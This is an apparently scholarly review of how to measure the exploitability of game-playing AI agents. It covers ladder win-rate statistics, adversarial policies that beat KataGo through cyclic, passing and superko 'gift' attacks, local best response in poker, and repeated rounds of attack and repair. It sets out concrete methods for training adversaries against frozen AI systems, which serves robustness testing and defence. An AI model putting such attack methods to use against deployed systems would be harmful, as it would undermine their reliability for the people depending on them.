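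Both intervals assume that games are independent, which is clearly wrong here. By Engadget's figures, four teams took at least 19 of the 42 wins, and WIN.gg describes winning streaks of up to ten games. If every team had a 0.58% chance in every game, the probability of winning ten particular games in a row would be about 4 in 10^23.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to adjust for results that come in related groups, such as several exam questions about one passage of text. The usual standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average, assumes that all n results are independent. Miller's version adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

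adjusted error² = usual error² + (1/n²) × sum of (s₁ − average) × (s₂ − average).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores in a pair, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If results within a group are unrelated, the extra terms roughly cancel. If results within a group are always identical, each group counts as a single observation. On one reading test, the adjustment tripled the standard error.

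In the Arena, each team is a group. Human wins were so rare that the adjusted error is roughly the square root of the sum of each team's squared wins, divided by the number of games. If 42 teams had won once each, the error would be √42 / 7,257, or 0.09 percentage points. But one team won ten games, three teams won three each and 23 won one each, so the error is √150 / 7,257, or 0.17 points. This is almost twice as large, which makes the 7,257 games about as informative as 2,000 independent ones.

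*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports 29 winning teams, but any division of the remaining 32 wins among the other 28 teams gives a sum of squared win counts between 140 and 152, so the result barely changes. A bigger problem is that the ten-win team contributes 100 of the 150. If that team hadn't played, the loss rate would have been about 0.44%. Because it depends so heavily on one team, even the adjusted error is only a rough guide.

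The more informative figure for robustness is how often the bot loses to a team that has already beaten it. According to GamesBeat, teams that beat the bot at least once won 24% of their games. If that percentage covers all their games combined, they played about 175. The 42 wins came from 29 teams, so 13 were repeat wins. Excluding the 29 first wins, these teams played at most about 146 games after first beating the bot. The bot therefore lost at least about 9% of its games against teams that had already beaten it, compared with about 0.4% against teams that hadn't.

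Skill explains part of that difference, since the winners were among the best players in the Arena and would have won more often than others even if they had learned nothing about the bot. Comparing each team's results before and after its first win would help separate skill from learning.

If a bot has never lost, its record can't show how its losses would cluster. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem in medicine in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*. They gave 2,424 children 10,249 dental treatments, none of which caused a reaction. If each treatment were an independent test, the upper limit on the risk would be 3/10,249, or 0.03%. If a child who tolerates one treatment tolerates them all, only the number of children counts, and the limit is 3/2,424, or 0.12%. The researchers couldn't estimate the correlation between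 treatments of the same child from their data, so they calculated limits for no correlation, a correlation of 0.5 and a perfect correlation.

The same correction can matter much more for a bot that often plays the same people. For a bot that beats 100 people 50 times each, the limit is 0.06% if all 5,000 games are independent, but 3% if each person always plays the same way.

### The chance that nobody tried the exploit

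If an exploit would appear in a share q of games, the chance that it appears in none of n games is (1 − q)^n. An exploit that would appear in one game in 1,000 has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of not appearing in 1,000 games.

| Share of games that would contain the exploit | Missed by 1,000 games | Missed by 3,000 games | Missed by 7,257 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 5% | 0.07% |
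| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 74% | 48% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 97% | 93% |

A record that contains the exploit may still not reveal it. The player may carry it out badly, and if it works only once, that game looks like any other loss for the bot.

The table also counts every game as a new chance for someone to think of the exploit. But a person who didn't think of it in the first game probably won't think of it in the fiftieth. Suppose 100 people play a bot 100 times each, and one person in 1,000 would think of the exploit. The chance that nobody does is 0.999^100, or about 90%, even though the record contains 10,000 games. If 10,000 different people played one game each, the chance would be about 0.005%.

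The Arena did well here because its games were spread across 3,193 teams, which played an average of only 2.3 games each. If the teams thought independently, an idea that one team in 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of occurring to at least one of them. But many teams took advice from the same forums. Sharing advice spreads an exploit quickly once somebody has found it, but it can also lead everyone to try the same few things.

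Extra games help least when all the players share a trait that keeps them from trying the exploit. Go players who trusted KataGo's evaluations had a reason to dismiss the cyclic attack, so another million games between them and KataGo might not have included it. If nobody in the group would try an exploit, q is zero and the chance of missing it stays at 100%, however many games they play.

Researchers who test chatbots have tried to predict rare failures from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a limited set of test queries to the much larger number a chatbot will receive in use. Its authors hope that, for many kinds of risk, past queries are representative of future ones.

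*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes one way a forecast from a small sample can fail. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a million uses will include about 100 dangerous cases, but a test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of including none. The forecast would then be based entirely on ordinary cases. A ladder record has the same weakness if the bot will later face many more opponents, or different ones.

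### What fifteen games against one attacker show

*Human games* reports that Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a bot ranked 9 dan. This is a much smaller sample than any ladder record, but it is enough to show that the bot would probably lose at least two-thirds of its games to him, since an exact 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from 68% to 99.8%.

The usual shortcut, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give 81% to 106%, but a win rate can't exceed 100%. The shortcut relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this shortcut for samples smaller than a few hundred.

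The interval applies to Pelrine's attack on that bot, and a weaker player might do much worse with the same plan. His games weren't strictly independent, because he could learn from each one. That matters less here than it does for a ladder, because one person beating the bot repeatedly is enough to show that it can be done.

Even his six wins in nine games against Leela Zero are strong evidence of a weakness, although the interval for his win rate runs from 30% to 93%. If a player of his strength would normally win one game in 100 against such a program, the chance of winning at least six of nine games would be less than one in ten billion.

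If Pelrine had lost all 15 games to JBXKata005, the upper limit on his win rate with the plan he used would have been 18%, and the losses would have provided almost no evidence about other plans.

### What ladder records are good for

A large public record is good evidence against exploits that are common, easy and worth using. If one Arena team in 100 had found a trick that nearly always worked, that trick alone would have produced about 32 winning teams. Only 29 teams won in total, and most of the winners were very strong players.

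The evidence is stronger because OpenAI had invited people to find out how exploitable its bot was. Players in the Arena played about seven times as many games as players at OpenAI's 2017 event, and they found no exploit as simple as creep pulling. OpenAI Five was probably harder to beat with a simple trick than the 2017 bot, although the comparison is imperfect because a plan for five people is harder to carry out than a plan for one.

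Ladder records also measure the risk from ordinary users, which is often what a developer needs to know. A Go club that wants a practice bot, for example, cares how it does against the club's members, and a weakness that none of them will ever exploit matters little. The estimate is useful only while opponents play as they did before. Once an exploit becomes public, the share of games that include it can rise quickly, and the old record will understate the losses.

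Straka and colleagues show that a win rate can be highly uncertain even when the total number of games is large. For their Generals.io bot, they give the lowest win rate consistent with each record at 95% confidence.

| Opponents | Games | Bot's win rate | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 1,069 | 82.0% | 79% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 73.8% | 68% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 64.0% | 51% |
| Human.exe, an older bot | 13 | 100% | 79% |

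The bot's lead over people in general is secure, but its record against shimatetsu is only just distinguishable from an even contest. The confidence limits are calculated as if games against the same person were independent. The researchers are more careful about the bot's ten weekly first places, which they call "one longitudinal record, not ten independent tests".

### Questions to ask of a reported win rate

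The number of different people who played matters at least as much as the number of games. The players' strength and the bot's results at each skill level also matter. One person played 249 of the 1,069 games between humans and the Generals.io bot, so the overall win rate partly reflects how the bot does against that person's style.

The same win rate can mean different things depending on what the opponents knew. AlphaStar's ladder opponents weren't told which games were against the bot, while Pelrine had studied games in which KataGo lost. Anyone reporting a win rate should say whether players knew they were facing a program, whether they could study its earlier games, and whether the program stayed the same throughout.

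How often people returned to play a bot shows whether they had time to learn from their games, and most Arena teams did not. Win rates for each attempt would be more useful than an overall win rate, because a bot that wins 99% of first games might win a much smaller share of twentieth games against the same opponents.

Players' incentives also matter. Irpan expected every professional team to try to beat OpenAI Five, since a team that could do it consistently would get a lot of free publicity, and one that failed wouldn't have to say anything. If people report only their successes, a bot will look weaker than it is. A complete log avoids this problem, but if the players were competing for rating points, it may contain few serious attempts to find a weakness.

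It also matters who beat the bot, when, and whether the winners used the same plan. If 42 teams each beat it once with different plans, that would suggest the bot sometimes loses to good play. Ten losses to one team using one plan are worth investigating, starting with the replays, because other teams may be able to copy the plan.

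## Searching for exploits on purpose

Researchers can search for exploits themselves instead of waiting for a ladder player to find one. They can keep one version of a bot fixed and look for a strategy that beats it, by calculation, by training a second program or by asking people to try.

### Why a failed search proves little

A successful attack sets a lower bound on a bot's exploitability, because no attacker can score more on average than the best response. The cyclic adversary's 72% win rate against KataGo at ten million visits gives a bound of about 0.22, or 0.08 after allowing for the small sample.

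An attacker who wins 30% of games also provides a lower bound on exploitability, but that bound is −0.2, which is uninformative because exploitability is never below zero. Either the bot is robust or the attacker is weak, and the score doesn't show which.

Keeping the bot fixed makes the search much easier, because its replies become part of the environment and the attacker faces a single-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can work on. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies* that assuming a fixed bot is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test one version and then stop changing it.

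### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers have measured exploitability for years. In two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, they can calculate it exactly. The no-limit game has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for an exact calculation, so researchers mostly compared no-limit bots by playing them against each other.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, a method that finds a lower bound on a bot's exploitability with little compute. In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold, match the current bet or raise by any amount up to all their remaining chips.

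The method keeps a probability for every pair of cards the bot might hold. At first all pairs are equally likely. Each time the bot acts, the method multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the bot would have acted that way with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the bot raises 90% of the time with two aces and 10% of the time with some weak hand, a raise on its first action makes the aces nine times as likely as that hand.

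The method then works out the expected gain from each possible bet:

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)].

P is the number of chips in the pot, c is the number needed to match the current bet, and a is the extra amount of the raise. f is the probability that the bot folds, and w is the chance of beating the hands it wouldn't fold. Suppose the pot holds 4 chips, there is nothing to match, and a bet of 4 would make the bot fold half the time. If w is 0.4, the bet is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4) = 2.4 chips. Checking with an even chance of winning is worth 2 chips, so the method bets.

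This calculation ignores all later betting. But the method still plays legal poker, so its average winnings can't exceed those of the true best response.

Lisý and Bowling tried local best response on four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Hyperborean 2013 and 2014 came from the University of Alberta, while Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in 2016. In each match between the top three bots that year, the winner gained less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand. The table gives the four bots' losses to local best response in the same unit.

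| Bot | Method may only fold or call | 56 bet sizes, from the first round | 56 bet sizes, from the third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750. Each of these bots lost more than four times that much in the last column.

Unfamiliar bet sizes explain little of this. The bots still lost between 2,597 and 4,040 when the method could bet only the pot or all its chips, and bots of this kind almost always prepare for both. Lisý and Bowling mainly blame card abstraction, in which a bot treats groups of similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve.

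The last two columns also show that a search can easily understate a weakness. Slumbot looked only slightly worse than a player who always folds when the method could bet from the first round, but it lost five times as much when the method waited until the third. Because the method looks only one action ahead, it bets too much too early, and the bot folds before the pot has grown.

The most striking failure involved a bot that didn't group its cards but had a strategy only for pot-sized and all-in bets. When the researchers limited both sides to those bets, an exact best response won 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while local best response lost 536. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 from the same bot. Someone who had run only the test with limited bets might have called the bot very hard to exploit.

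Competition rank was also a poor guide to how much local best response could win from a bot. Slumbot beat Act1 at the competition, but local best response won less from Act1 than from Slumbot. This doesn't prove that Act1 is less exploitable, since these winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability.

Local best response needs to know how the bot would play every hand it could hold. A human opponent never knows this, so the bots' losses to the method don't show how much a person could win from them. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, pairs local best response with a second test, which trains a learning program against the bot and then has the two play repeatedly. This second test needs far less knowledge of poker, and researchers have used versions of it in other games.

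### Adversaries that never stand up

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries in games between simulated robots. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play against older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. It could see how the victim moved but nothing inside the victim's network.

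In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker, trained by self-play, stopped the runner 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker stopped it 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, which then won 99% of the games. The adversary had therefore been winning because the runner could see its position. Hiding the ordinary blocker's position, by contrast, made the runner play worse. Unfamiliar behaviour alone didn't explain the adversary's wins, since a blocker that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of the time.

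The attack did less well in sumo, where a player who falls loses immediately. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when both players had four-legged bodies.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has more ways to confuse its victim when it controls more joints. Four-legged bodies may also be harder to topple. Under either explanation, the sumo victims could still have a serious weakness that this amount of training didn't find.

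### How victim-play works in Go

Wang and colleagues combined this idea with the way KataGo learns, and called the result *victim-play*. The adversary plays its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from positions where it is about to move, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary started with random network weights, so none of its play was copied from KataGo, and it lost almost every game at first. It could still learn from those losses because networks of this type predict other things besides the winner, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game.

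The adversary's search differs from KataGo's only in how it predicts the opponent's moves. KataGo's search models the opponent as a copy of KataGo. The adversary's search instead runs the victim's network on each position where the victim is to move, and picks a move from the resulting probabilities. The adversary must be able to run that network on any position, which anyone can do with KataGo, but it doesn't need to read the weights.

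The simplest version treats the victim as choosing moves without search. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of its turns. Against a victim using 4,096 visits, this would take thousands of network evaluations for each simulated reply instead of one. The researchers therefore used the simple version for training and for most tests.

The curriculum solved the problem of the early losses. KataGo's developers have published networks from its entire training history, so the adversary could begin against a weak early one and move to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. The cyclic adversary first faced eleven networks playing without search. The team then gave the last network 2 visits, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

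### The passing exploit and the rule that stopped it

The first adversary produced this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took about 92,000 games and as much computation as one V100 graphics processor does in 20 days, which is 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass consecutively. The adversary secured one corner and left some weak stones scattered through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, as if the game were already won, and the adversary passed too. Because of those stones, the scoring rules gave KataGo no points for most of its empty area, and it lost.

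Some Go players objected that this was a technicality, since people would agree to remove the hopeless stones before counting. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as an input and played with its settings for human-style scoring off. The pass was therefore a real error, but a shallow one, since even a hand-written program called Edge won almost half its games as White against the same network. A little search also helped KataGo. At 8 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games, though it won 88% when it simulated KataGo's search.

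The team stopped the exploit with a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves outside territory that the opponent can never take from it. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games.

The rule made the bot slightly weaker. Against the ordinary bot, the defended one won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits, a deficit of about 30 rating points. The rule also created a new weakness. In a standoff called a *seki*, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave it alone. When only such moves remained, the rule forced the defended bot to play one. In one position, the ordinary bot passed and won by 8.5 points, while the defended bot lost by 25.5.

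The researchers learned of this only because another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, began setting up such standoffs. That adversary consistently beat the defended bot but lost to the ordinary one.

### What the cyclic adversary cost

After the passing exploit was blocked, the team repeated the attack from a random start, which produced the cyclic adversary. This adversary took far longer to train, and its results against the defended bot at 4,096 visits improved as follows.

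| Training (V100 days) | Share of KataGo's training computation | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The shares are probably slight overestimates, because the team could calculate only a minimum for KataGo's training compute. The adversary played about a million games, fewer than 2% of KataGo's total, but the later games took a lot of compute because the victim searched so much before each move.

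These search times matter when a shorter search finds nothing. A team that had spent only the 20 days needed for the passing exploit would almost certainly have missed the cyclic one. An adversary learns whichever exploit wins soonest, so while the passing exploit was available, it was unlikely to learn a harder one. Other exploits may therefore remain after the first is found and fixed.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack, developed at around the same time. The attack starts from local best response but replaces the one-step calculation with a tree search. It also replaces the assumption about later betting with a network that learns how good each position is. In a card game, the search draws the opponent's hidden cards according to how likely they are given the opponent's past play. Go has no hidden information, so the attack in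 Go closely resembles victim-play.

They attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go and other board games. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. By the scoring used for KataGo, the copy's exploitability was at least 0.40 without search and 0.15 with it.

The cyclic adversary's results are stronger, but the two victims aren't directly comparable because nobody had tested this AlphaZero against people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits it plays somewhere between the level of a high-ranking professional and slightly above any human. The difference in results could come from the victims or from the length and design of the training. Still, two teams used similar methods to attack two strong Go programs, and both succeeded.

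### Attackers inside AlphaStar's training

DeepMind included attackers in AlphaStar's training. Vinyals and colleagues describe twelve agents that learned at the same time. Three were *main agents*, one for each race in the game, which DeepMind wanted to make strong. The other nine were *exploiters*, which were trained to expose weaknesses.

Three of the nine exploiters, the *main exploiters*, played only against the main agents and their earlier versions. The other six, the *league exploiters*, looked for weaknesses across the whole pool of past agents. When an exploiter beat all its targets in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy of it in the pool. A main exploiter was then reset to an agent that only imitated human play, and started looking again. The main agents kept playing against the saved copies, so they had to learn to counter those strategies without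 forgetting how to beat the others.

Ordinary self-play does not reward a strategy that beats one opponent but loses to everyone else. Exploiters are rewarded for finding such strategies, so training against exploiters should remove many weaknesses that self-play would leave. Wang and colleagues mention it among the methods that may be more robust than self-play but require more computation.

The same design also limits AlphaStar's exploiters. Because they start from human play, they are more likely to find strategies that resemble human ones. The cyclic adversary started from random moves and learned a plan that looked hopeless for most of the game. AlphaStar's exploiters also had limited time before each restart, and the agents they attacked kept changing. An exploiter that timed out below a 70% win rate may have been close to a working attack.

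MAESTRO, a training method in Samvelyan's thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), varies the setting along with the opponent. It stores difficult maps separately for each opponent in a pool, then trains the learner on the combinations where it falls furthest short. The hardest combination may not pair the hardest opponent with the hardest map, because in laser tag, for example, an opponent might be dangerous only where there are many walls. The learner still meets only the opponents in the pool, so a strategy that none of them plays remains untested.

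### Professional testers in Quake III

In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether people could learn to beat their agents with practice. The agents played Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other freely, played continuously against a fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, the testers were winning 25% of games and drawing 6.3%, so the agents still won more than two-thirds.

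Games lasted five minutes, so the testers had time for well over a hundred. That is more practice than even the most persistent players had against OpenAI Five, and the testers knew that the agents would not change. They had a good chance of finding any weakness that two skilled people could find by trial and error in a day or so.

However, the study gives no useful bound on the agents' exploitability. With draws counted as half a win, the testers scored about 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected under perfect play. The study also does not show how the agents would fare against a trained adversary. Kellin Pelrine beat the Go bots only after a program had found the strategy for him, so his success is little evidence of what he would have discovered alone in twelve hours.

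### Searching for positions instead of opponents

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a bot plays badly. Its target was TiZero, a program that had learned, partly by self-play, to control a team of eleven in a simulated football game.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each one, tries to find a situation with the ball there that TiZero plays badly. It takes a stored situation, changes it slightly and estimates TiZero's *regret*, which is how much worse TiZero does there than some reference player would. If the regret is higher than that of the situation already stored for the same cell and reference player, the new situation replaces the old one. The result is a map of errors all over the pitch, whereas an ordinary adversary would tend to settle on whichever error won most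 often.

Samvelyan, whose thesis includes this work, reports that the errors included poor finishing in front of goal and mistakes about the offside rule. A developer can learn more from such a list than from a single win rate.

A situation that a bot plays badly is an exploit only if an opponent can bring it about. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to a 2022 study by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two chosen moves to the board. One of the added moves was KataGo's own, and KataGo evaluated it as poor. An opponent who could force KataGo to make such moves would have easier ways to win. The same doubt applies to MADRID's situations until someone shows that ordinary play can reach them.

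The search also depends on its reference players, some of which were other versions of TiZero. If they all make the same mistake as TiZero, the regret is zero and the search misses it. A search like this could have missed KataGo's error with rings if every reference player had been a similar Go program.

### Access, cost and null results

The methods differ in what the attacker must be able to do, and so in what their failures mean.

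| Method | Access needed | Cost | What finding nothing would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local best response | The bot's probabilities for every hand it could hold | Up to 8 hours per batch of 1,000 hands | Very little, unless the result holds across many settings |
| Robot adversary | Games against a fixed bot | 8 hours on 4 processor cores | A short training run found no easy way to confuse the bot |
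| Victim-play in Go | The network's output for any position | 20 to 2,223 V100 days | No exploit was learnable within that budget |
| AlphaStar's exploiters | Control of the bot's training | A large part of a 44-day training run | The bot withstood attacks that began from human play |
| Professional testers | Games against a fixed bot | 12 hours for two people | Skilled people are unlikely to find an exploit quickly |
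| MADRID | Control of the starting situation, and reference players | Many simulated games for each cell | No reference player did clearly better than the bot |

A researcher can make a null result more informative by first trying the method on a bot with a known weakness. Lisý and Bowling did this with a poker bot that always calls. With 200 big blinds each, the best response is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything on the better half of its hands, which wins three-quarters of those bets:

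0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

Local best response won 34 when it could bet from the first round and 49 when it waited until the third. The test revealed this fault in its timing, which also appeared against the competition bots. Timbers and colleagues similarly checked their method in games small enough to calculate the best response exactly, and it came close. A method that passes such a test may still fail in a game as large as Go. But if a method misses a known weakness in a simple bot, its failure to beat a strong bot gives little reason to trust that bot.

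## Whether repairs hold

A developer who learns of an exploit can train the bot until that exploit stops working. An attacker can then retrain against the repaired bot. OpenAI's item fix for its one-on-one Dota bot addressed a build that had already beaten the bot. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early created a weakness that another adversary soon used. Researchers have tested three possible repairs for the cyclic attack in Go. The original adversary rarely beat the resulting bots, but adversaries retrained against them often won.

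### Training from ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo plays these games out against itself, and what happens to the rings can correct its estimates. The developers later added positions that Go players had found online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, according to Tseng and colleagues. This gives KataGo more practice with large, vulnerable rings than ordinary self-play, where they rarely appear.

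After two months, Wu wrote in *Go has been un-solved* that KataGo's move choices and win estimates had changed dramatically in many ring positions and were still improving. By May 2023, a KataGo network playing without search beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Tony Wang's team then retrained the adversary against that network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later networks, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training on these positions as the May 2023 network.

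| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained original | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | "Continuous" | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | "Big" | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | "Big" | 65,536 | 56% |

Over several months, the team kept switching the "continuous" adversary's opponent to the newest KataGo network. The adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests the repair had left it fewer ways to win. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%.

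The team then trained the "big" adversary, which leads KataGo into forming a larger, oblong ring. This took 293 V100 days, not counting the training of the May 2023 adversary it started from. The team stopped while the adversary's win rate was still rising, because games against a bot that searches so much take a lot of compute.

At 4,096 visits, the adversaries trained against the May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 networks beat them in 47%, 65% and 75% of games, respectively. The increase doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries were trained differently. At 65,536 visits, the big adversary won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, while the continuous adversary won 27%. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, concludes that the December network was harder to attack but that its defences were incomplete.

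Wu explained why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings differ in their size, the size of any eye they contain, how solidly their stones connect, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has. He lists about ten such features, and ten features with only two possible values each would give 1,024 kinds of ring. KataGo learns about ordinary groups from millions of games, but too little of that knowledge carries over to rings. What it learns about one kind of ring doesn't carry over well to another either, so an adversary needs to find only one kind that KataGo still misjudges.

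### The gift attack

Tseng's team also trained an adversary to use an exploit that doesn't involve rings. They started it from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before the cyclic attack had emerged, so that it might learn a different one. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

The attack depends on *superko*, a rule that prevents endless repetition. The version used in these games bans any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo has one stone beside a dead enemy group. It needlessly adds a second stone, and the adversary captures both by playing one stone of its own. KataGo can't capture that stone by playing again where its first stone stood, because this would restore the board to how it was before KataGo added the second stone. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses the extra turn to make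 its dead group live.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page of games with commentary, shows how this decides a game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 263 the adversary made one eye in a dead group at the top of the board, and at move 344 KataGo offered two stones there. The adversary captured them and completed a second eye at move 347. KataGo made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

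KataGo had trained under superko, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Yet in these positions, the network's predictions didn't change when Wu changed the version of the rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the same shapes appear in normal games, where they are harmless after a different order of moves. That would explain why KataGo misses the danger, but not why it offers the stones, since it would gain nothing from the exchange even without superko.

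The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it much more easily than the error with rings. The adversary's win rate falls sharply above about 1,024 visits. After the developers added gift positions to KataGo's training in February 2024, the same adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues don't report retraining it against that network, so those games show only that the old version of the attack stopped working.

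The repair for rings probably didn't cause this weakness, since Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions too. The adversary had learned to set up these positions only against the newer network, so it never beat the 2022 one.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to wait for someone to find each new attack. Tseng's team tried to find new attacks first by training the bot and an adversary in turn, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the bot against the latest adversary until the bot's win rate stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved bot.

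The bot played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. KataGo's own training included a far smaller share of adversarial games. At 4,096 visits, the final bot was about 107 rating points weaker than the 2022 network but still clearly superhuman.

The bot quickly learned to win over 95% of games against each adversary at 256 visits, and the final version beat all the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play badly in other respects. Every new adversary used a ring, but the group inside it varied. Some made that group very large, some set up repeated captures in it, and the last one built a small diamond. A person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but the bot had to learn each variation.

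The last adversary, which no version of the bot had trained against, won 59% of games against the final bot at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the adversary, including all the earlier stages, took 26% as much computation as training the bot.

This adversary had a long head start because it had been trained alongside the bot. An outside attacker would see only the finished bot, so the team also trained an adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took just under 5% of the computation used to train the bot, counting the original KataGo training and all the adversaries used in the repair. The nine rounds alone, with the original adversary, took about 6,600 V100 days, and the new adversary took 1,401.

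The new adversary gets the bot to connect parts of its ring with *bamboo joints*. In this shape, two pairs of stones face each other across a gap, and if the opponent plays in the gap, the bot can connect by playing beside that stone. At the end, the adversary threatens to cut one of these joints. The bot connects it, which fills the ring's last safe liberty and lets the adversary capture the whole ring. The bot could instead have captured one of the many loose stones around the ring.

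But at 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of games. A third adversary, which opens by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. If the team had trained only these two, the bot would have looked fairly secure at high search, but the last adversary in the series won 59% at 4,096 visits.

The middle rounds were similarly misleading. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the bots they had trained to beat, so a developer who stopped there might have thought the repair was complete. The final adversary beat all of those bots. The earlier adversaries probably failed because their training runs were short or because they kept refining a poor attack.

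Training progress is also a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. An adversary that the team started from KataGo's own network did not improve in 50 million training steps. A defender who sees an attack stall therefore can't tell whether the bot is robust or the attacker chose a poor starting point.

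### A different kind of network

The third experiment tested Wu's idea that convolutional networks are badly suited to judging rings because information has to pass from point to point. The team trained a Go bot with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small patches. Each patch can take information from any other in a single layer, whether the two are adjacent or on opposite sides of a ring.

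The vision transformer bot learned by self-play in much the same way as KataGo, and the team estimated that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it reached ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on this experiment, describes the bot's loss to Ryan Li, who opened with the Flying Dagger. KataGo had been weak in that opening until it trained on hand-made positions. The transformer hadn't trained on those positions, so self-play had left it with the same weakness, even though it was a different kind of network. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch, and the bot won.

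Without retraining, the original cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After another 409 V100 days of training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of his new attacks to carry out.

The bot also failed on smaller boards, which is evidence against the objection that its 16-layer network was too small to handle rings on a full board. The retrained adversary beat it on a 13×13 board, and the team constructed an 11×11 position in which the bot estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% although Black was winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the bot evaluated the original position correctly.

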